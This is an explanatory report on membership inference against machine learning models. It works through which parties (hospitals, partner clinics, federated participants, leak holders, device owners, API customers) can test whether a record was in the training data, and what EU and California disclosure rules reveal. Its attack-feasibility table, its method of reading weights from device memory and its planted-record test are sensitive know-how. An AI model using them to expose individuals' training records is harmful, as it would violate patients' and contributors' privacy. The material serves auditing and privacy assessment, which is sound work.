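A thief who copies a hospital's training folder has the complete list of training samples, and so does a researcher who downloads a published dataset. Other attackers may have only part of the data. A partner clinic that contributed 500 of the hospital's 10,000 training files knows those 500 but has no list of the rest. If it also has the model's weights, it can use its own files to learn how the model responds to members, and then test whether the file of a patient from elsewhere was used in training. Wu and Cao accept that an attacker can often learn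 part of the training data of a publicly available model.

Someone with only a candidate pool, such as the kidney clinic's register, still has to work out which records the developer used. An auditor may already know this, but wants to find out how much others could learn from the model.

### Four questions about any claimed scenario

Before accepting that an attacker "knows part of the training data", an auditor should ask:

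1. Are the samples certainly members?
2. Do they resemble the records that the attacker wants to test?
3. Are there enough of them?
4. Does the same person have the weights, or at least the activations?

**Certainty.** Sending a record to a developer doesn't make it a training record, because developers discard duplicates and poor-quality records and keep some back for testing. Suppose that only a share *a* of the supposed members are real ones, and that the rest look like any other non-members. An attack with a true AUC of A will then appear to have an AUC of

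a × A + (1 − a) × 0.5

because a mislabelled non-member outscores another non-member only half the time. If the hospital used 300 of the partner clinic's 500 files, a is 0.6, and a true AUC of 0.75 appears as 0.65. An attack model trained on those labels also has a weaker contrast to learn from.

If all the known members come from the partner clinic and all the known non-members come from elsewhere, the attack model may learn to recognise the clinic instead of membership, much as classifiers on date-based test sets learn to recognise the period. A clinic that sent a random half of its 1,000 files can avoid this because the other half are non-members from the same source, but a clinic that sent all its files has no non-members of its own to use for comparison.

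A few hundred known members may be enough to set a threshold or fit a classifier with a few inputs. The attack model of Nasr and colleagues needed more than 10,000 known members to beat a black-box attack on AlexNet.

The need for access to both the model weights and known training samples probably rules out more scenarios than any other requirement. People who supply training data often never receive the weights, while people who download the weights often know little about the training data. A supplier and a downloader could cooperate, but anyone claiming an attack that depends on this should state the assumption.

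### Developers, auditors and regulators

The developer has the weights and every training record. *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020) used the attack of Nasr and colleagues to help a data owner choose between two defences, adding noise to the records before training or adding it to the gradients during training. The attacker knows half of the members and half of the non-members, which is a demanding assumption for an outsider, but the data owner can easily meet it. When privacy was measured by the attack's AUC, both defences offered a similar trade-off between privacy and accuracy, although their values of ε were very different, so an owner who compared only ε would have rejected adding noise to the records too quickly.

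An outside auditor can run the same tests if the developer hands over the weights and the records, but then has to trust the developer's list of which records were used in training. If some records listed as non-members were used in training, the measured leakage will be too low. The auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the list with the training logs or getting a copy of the list before training starts.

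Regulators may also get this kind of access. The European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). However, the AI Office will supervise developers' public summaries of training content without checking whether developers used specific content, according to the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (European Commission, 2025).

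### Participants in federated learning

A clinic that takes part in federated learning receives the shared weights in every round and knows which of its own files it used. If four clinics train on 2,500 files each, every clinic knows a quarter of the combined training set.

The attack can be less accurate when the attacker's known members don't resemble the records it targets. For example, a clinic that mostly treats children has few known members that resemble another clinic's elderly patients. The attacking clinic can estimate how much this matters by leaving one group of its own patients out of the attack model's training data and then testing the attack on that group.

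The server has no patient files, so unless it gets some elsewhere, it can only use attacks that need no known members. The evidence for all these attacks comes from researchers' experiments, not from incidents in working systems.

### People who contributed records

Many people have supplied text to AI developers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included data from paid contractors, data-labelling services and users who had opted in. Any of these people may have kept copies. But users who opt in only give the company permission to use their conversations, and can't tell whether it did. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is no more definite, stating that the company "may use interactions" with products such as ChatGPT.

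Asking the developer about its training data may not produce an answer. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent formal requests for personal data to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

Publishers also have difficulty establishing that a model was trained on their articles. The press publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court has referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice's adviser found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*), though the judges don't have to follow this advice. An article on the open web is therefore only a possible member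 of the training set.

None of these contributors has the weights of Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini. A contributor is in a much stronger position if the developer sends back the finished model, as the hospital might do for its partner clinic. If the hospital also confirms that it used all 500 files, the clinic has 500 confirmed members and white-box access. The attack's success on other patients then depends mostly on how similar they are to the clinic's own.

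### Public datasets and public base models

The training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 are public, so anyone can get as many known training samples for these models as they need. But an attack is unnecessary when the dataset is published, because searching it is a more reliable way to find out whether it contains a text.

Known members are more useful when a developer trains a model on both a public dataset and private records, because the attacker can train a classifier on the public part and use it to test for the private part. The classifier may still transfer poorly if the two parts differ too much. For example, the known members might be web pages and the private records medical notes. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers transferred poorly even between scientific papers and Wikipedia.

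An attacker who has the collection the developer drew from can use ImpMIA. Golbari and colleagues also suggest it for people who want to check whether a model trained on their own dataset. This second use is limited because the attack assumes that the pool of candidate samples contains a substantial share of the training set, for example more than 10%. A photographer with 5,000 pictures would meet this condition only if the model had trained on fewer than about 50,000 images. For a model trained on a billion images, the pool would have to include about 100 million of them.

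The hospital might also fine-tune a public language model on private notes and then publish the result. An attacker may know much of the public model's original training text, but those samples belong to the original training set, not the hospital's. The original developer may have trained on each text once, while the hospital trained on its notes many times, so the two groups could leave very different traces in the model.

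The public model's weights are more useful here than its known members, because an attacker can initialize shadow models with them or use them to compute a baseline loss for each note.

### Records recovered from the model

An attacker can sometimes extract training records from the model. Golbari and colleagues describe earlier work that reconstructed dozens of training images almost pixel for pixel from a network's weights. Those methods worked only on simple networks trained on at most a few thousand examples. With a language model, an attacker can look for long passages that the model continues word for word.

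Word-for-word text from a chatbot isn't proof of membership, because many chatbots look up web pages before they answer. In the Like Company case, Szpunar accepts that the Gemini chatbot presumably used the publisher's articles to answer questions, even though nothing suggests that Google trained the models on them. An attacker who runs downloaded weights offline can rule out such lookups. Even then, common passages, such as a standard consent form, are weak evidence about any one document, because many documents contain them.

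Recovered records are also unrepresentative of the training set, since they are the ones the model memorised best. An attacker who sets a gradient-norm threshold that catches 95% of them might catch far fewer ordinary members.

### Planted records

A developer who plants artificial records before training, as CroissantLLM's developers did, knows which ones are members. An outsider who owns a website can try something similar by writing 1,000 versions of a passage, each with a different invented code, and publishing one of them at random. After the model is released, the owner computes its loss on all 1,000 versions. If the developer never trained on the page, the published version has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss.

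This test needs no known members and works wherever the owner can compute the loss. Training an attack model would be harder because the owner would have to plant hundreds of different passages, confirm that the developer kept them, and hope that what the attack model learned from artificial text also applied to real documents.

### Leaks and lawsuits

Reports of leaked training data may describe something less useful to an attacker than training samples. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet that the data-labelling company Surge AI reportedly created and left in an open Google Drive folder. It listed websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. The list gives possible sources but doesn't show which pages the workers used or what Anthropic trained on.

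A partial leak of actual records would be more dangerous. If criminals published 3,000 of the hospital's 10,000 training files, anyone with the model's weights could use those files to test whether other patients' records were in the training set. They would first have to establish that the leaked files came from the training set and not from the hospital's general archive.

Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to training data. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* had experts search training data on computers that OpenAI provided. Such experts can identify known members, but courts often restrict what they may copy and how they may use it. They also have little need for a membership attack while they can search the data directly. An attack would be more useful if the developer had deleted the data and kept the model.

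### What the EU's disclosure rules reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
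|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if available, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer has licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites crawled by the developer | The top 10% of domains, ranked by amount of content |
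| User data | Whether the developer used it, and which products it came from |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The summary therefore covers sources, not individual records. The Commission states that developers don't have to disclose the specific data or works they used. It recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders who ask whether they used content from a particular website.

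An attacker could still use a named dataset as a candidate pool if the developer used only part of it, and the unused part may provide non-members from the same source. The template also has a field for the latest date of data collection. Anything written after that date is a known non-member, though splitting by date has its usual drawbacks.

Developers have disclosed less than the template asks for. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a free archive of web pages. OpenAI gives categories such as research repositories and government resources instead of the domain names the template asks for, but it does give the date of its most recent data, 6 August 2026. Common Crawl is so large that computing a gradient for every page would be impractical even for someone who had the weights.

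According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, none of the other developers had named the specific websites they crawled.

A well-written summary isn't necessarily useful to an attacker either. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the five summaries they could find in January 2026. The summary for Bria's image model got 87% for transparency, compared with 33% for Microsoft's Phi. But Bria reported using only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data, so the high score doesn't mean readers can identify any training image.

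### What California's rules reveal

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The law lists 12 topics, including the number of data points, the dates of collection, whether the data contain personal information, and "the sources or owners of the datasets" (ETO Agora, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). It doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

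The first disclosures were even less specific than the EU summaries. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the data behind all its systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions public data, data from partners, users and trainers, and synthetic data, but doesn't name any datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic also gave only broad descriptions.

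The courts may still change what developers have to publish. xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech and could expose its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in effect.

Another California bill, AB 412, would come much closer to providing known members because it would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. It was still before the legislature in June 2026, when a Techdirt article argued that developers couldn't comply because nobody has a complete, machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Even a complete list of the works a developer trained on might not show which editions or passages it used.

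### Who has access to the weights or activations

The easiest way to get white-box access is to download a published model, which may come with almost no information about its training data. Thinking Machines Lab released all 975 billion weights of Inkling, which was trained on 45 trillion tokens, but the software developer Simon Willison found almost nothing of interest in its training data documentation. Someone who downloads Inkling therefore gets white-box access without any known training samples.

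Inkling's size is another obstacle. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up nearly two terabytes, so computing its gradients requires a large cluster. Activations require less compute.

Attackers can also get weights from models that run on phones and other devices. A user who controls the device's operating system can read a model from ordinary memory. To prevent this, a developer can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights but lets other software send inputs and read outputs.

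*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a design by the chip company Arm. Protecting the whole model reduced the success rate of membership inference by 8.3% on average, but increased the number of instructions the processor executed by up to 22%. The tests used a simulator because no compatible hardware existed yet, so the paper describes its performance figures as preliminary.

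The small reduction makes sense because the protection removes only the advantage of white-box access, and an attacker can still use the model's outputs. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't consider physical attacks or attacks that exploit side effects such as timing. They cite evidence that protecting only part of a model isn't enough, since the exposed weights can still reveal information about the training data.

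A hosted model normally returns only outputs, although Wang and colleagues computed a last-layer gradient through a public interface. Some services also return embeddings, which are lists of numbers taken from a hidden layer, so a customer can read one set of activations without having the weights. To train a classifier on those activations, the customer would still need known members or a shadow model whose units matched the target's.

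### What each position makes possible

In the last column of the table, "documented" means there is a public example of someone holding what the row describes, not that anyone in that position has carried out an attack.

| Position | Weights | Known members | Population samples | Candidate pool | Attacks that remain possible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, or auditor with full access | Yes | All | Records kept out of training | Yes | All, including the Inverse Hessian Attack on small models | Documented |
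| Federated server | In every round | None | Only from outside | No | Attacks on clients' updates; GLiR with population samples | Experiments |
| Federated participant | In every round | Its own records | Its own unused records | No | Attack model trained on known members; GLiR | Experiments |
| User, contractor or publisher whose text may have trained a hosted model | No | Unconfirmed | Their other texts | No | Black-box attacks | Documented (Claude users) |
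| Partner that supplied records and received the model | Yes | Its own records, if the developer confirms their use | Records it didn't send | No | Attack model trained on known members; shadow models | Plausible |
| Anyone, if the developer published the weights and training data | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | All, but a search answers the question | Documented (Pythia, OLMo 2) |
| Anyone, if the developer published only the weights | Yes | None | Sometimes | No | Thresholds on gradients; shadow or proxy models if the target is small | Documented (Inkling) |
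| Someone with the weights and the collection the developer drew from | Yes | None | Sometimes | Yes | ImpMIA; shadow models | Plausible |
| Someone with a privately fine-tuned version of a public model | Yes | Of the public model only | Sometimes | No | Comparison with the public model; shadow models with the same starting weights | Plausible |
| Someone who recovered records from a model | Sometimes | A few, unrepresentative | Sometimes | No | Thresholds, with caution | Documented for small networks |
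| Someone who planted records | Sometimes | The planted ones, once confirmed | Unpublished versions | No | Comparing losses across versions; attack model if there are many | Documented for developers, plausible for outsiders |
| Holder of a partial leak | Only if available elsewhere | The leaked records | Sometimes | No | Attack model trained on known members, if the weights are available | Plausible |
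| Expert in a lawsuit | Only if the court allows it | Yes, with restrictions | Sometimes | Yes, with restrictions | Whatever the court permits | Documented for access to data |
| Owner of a device that runs the model | Yes, unless the hardware protects them | None | Sometimes | No | As for published weights, or black-box attacks if protected | Plausible |
| Customer of a hosted model | No | None | Sometimes | No | Black-box attacks; a few attacks on the last layer | Documented |
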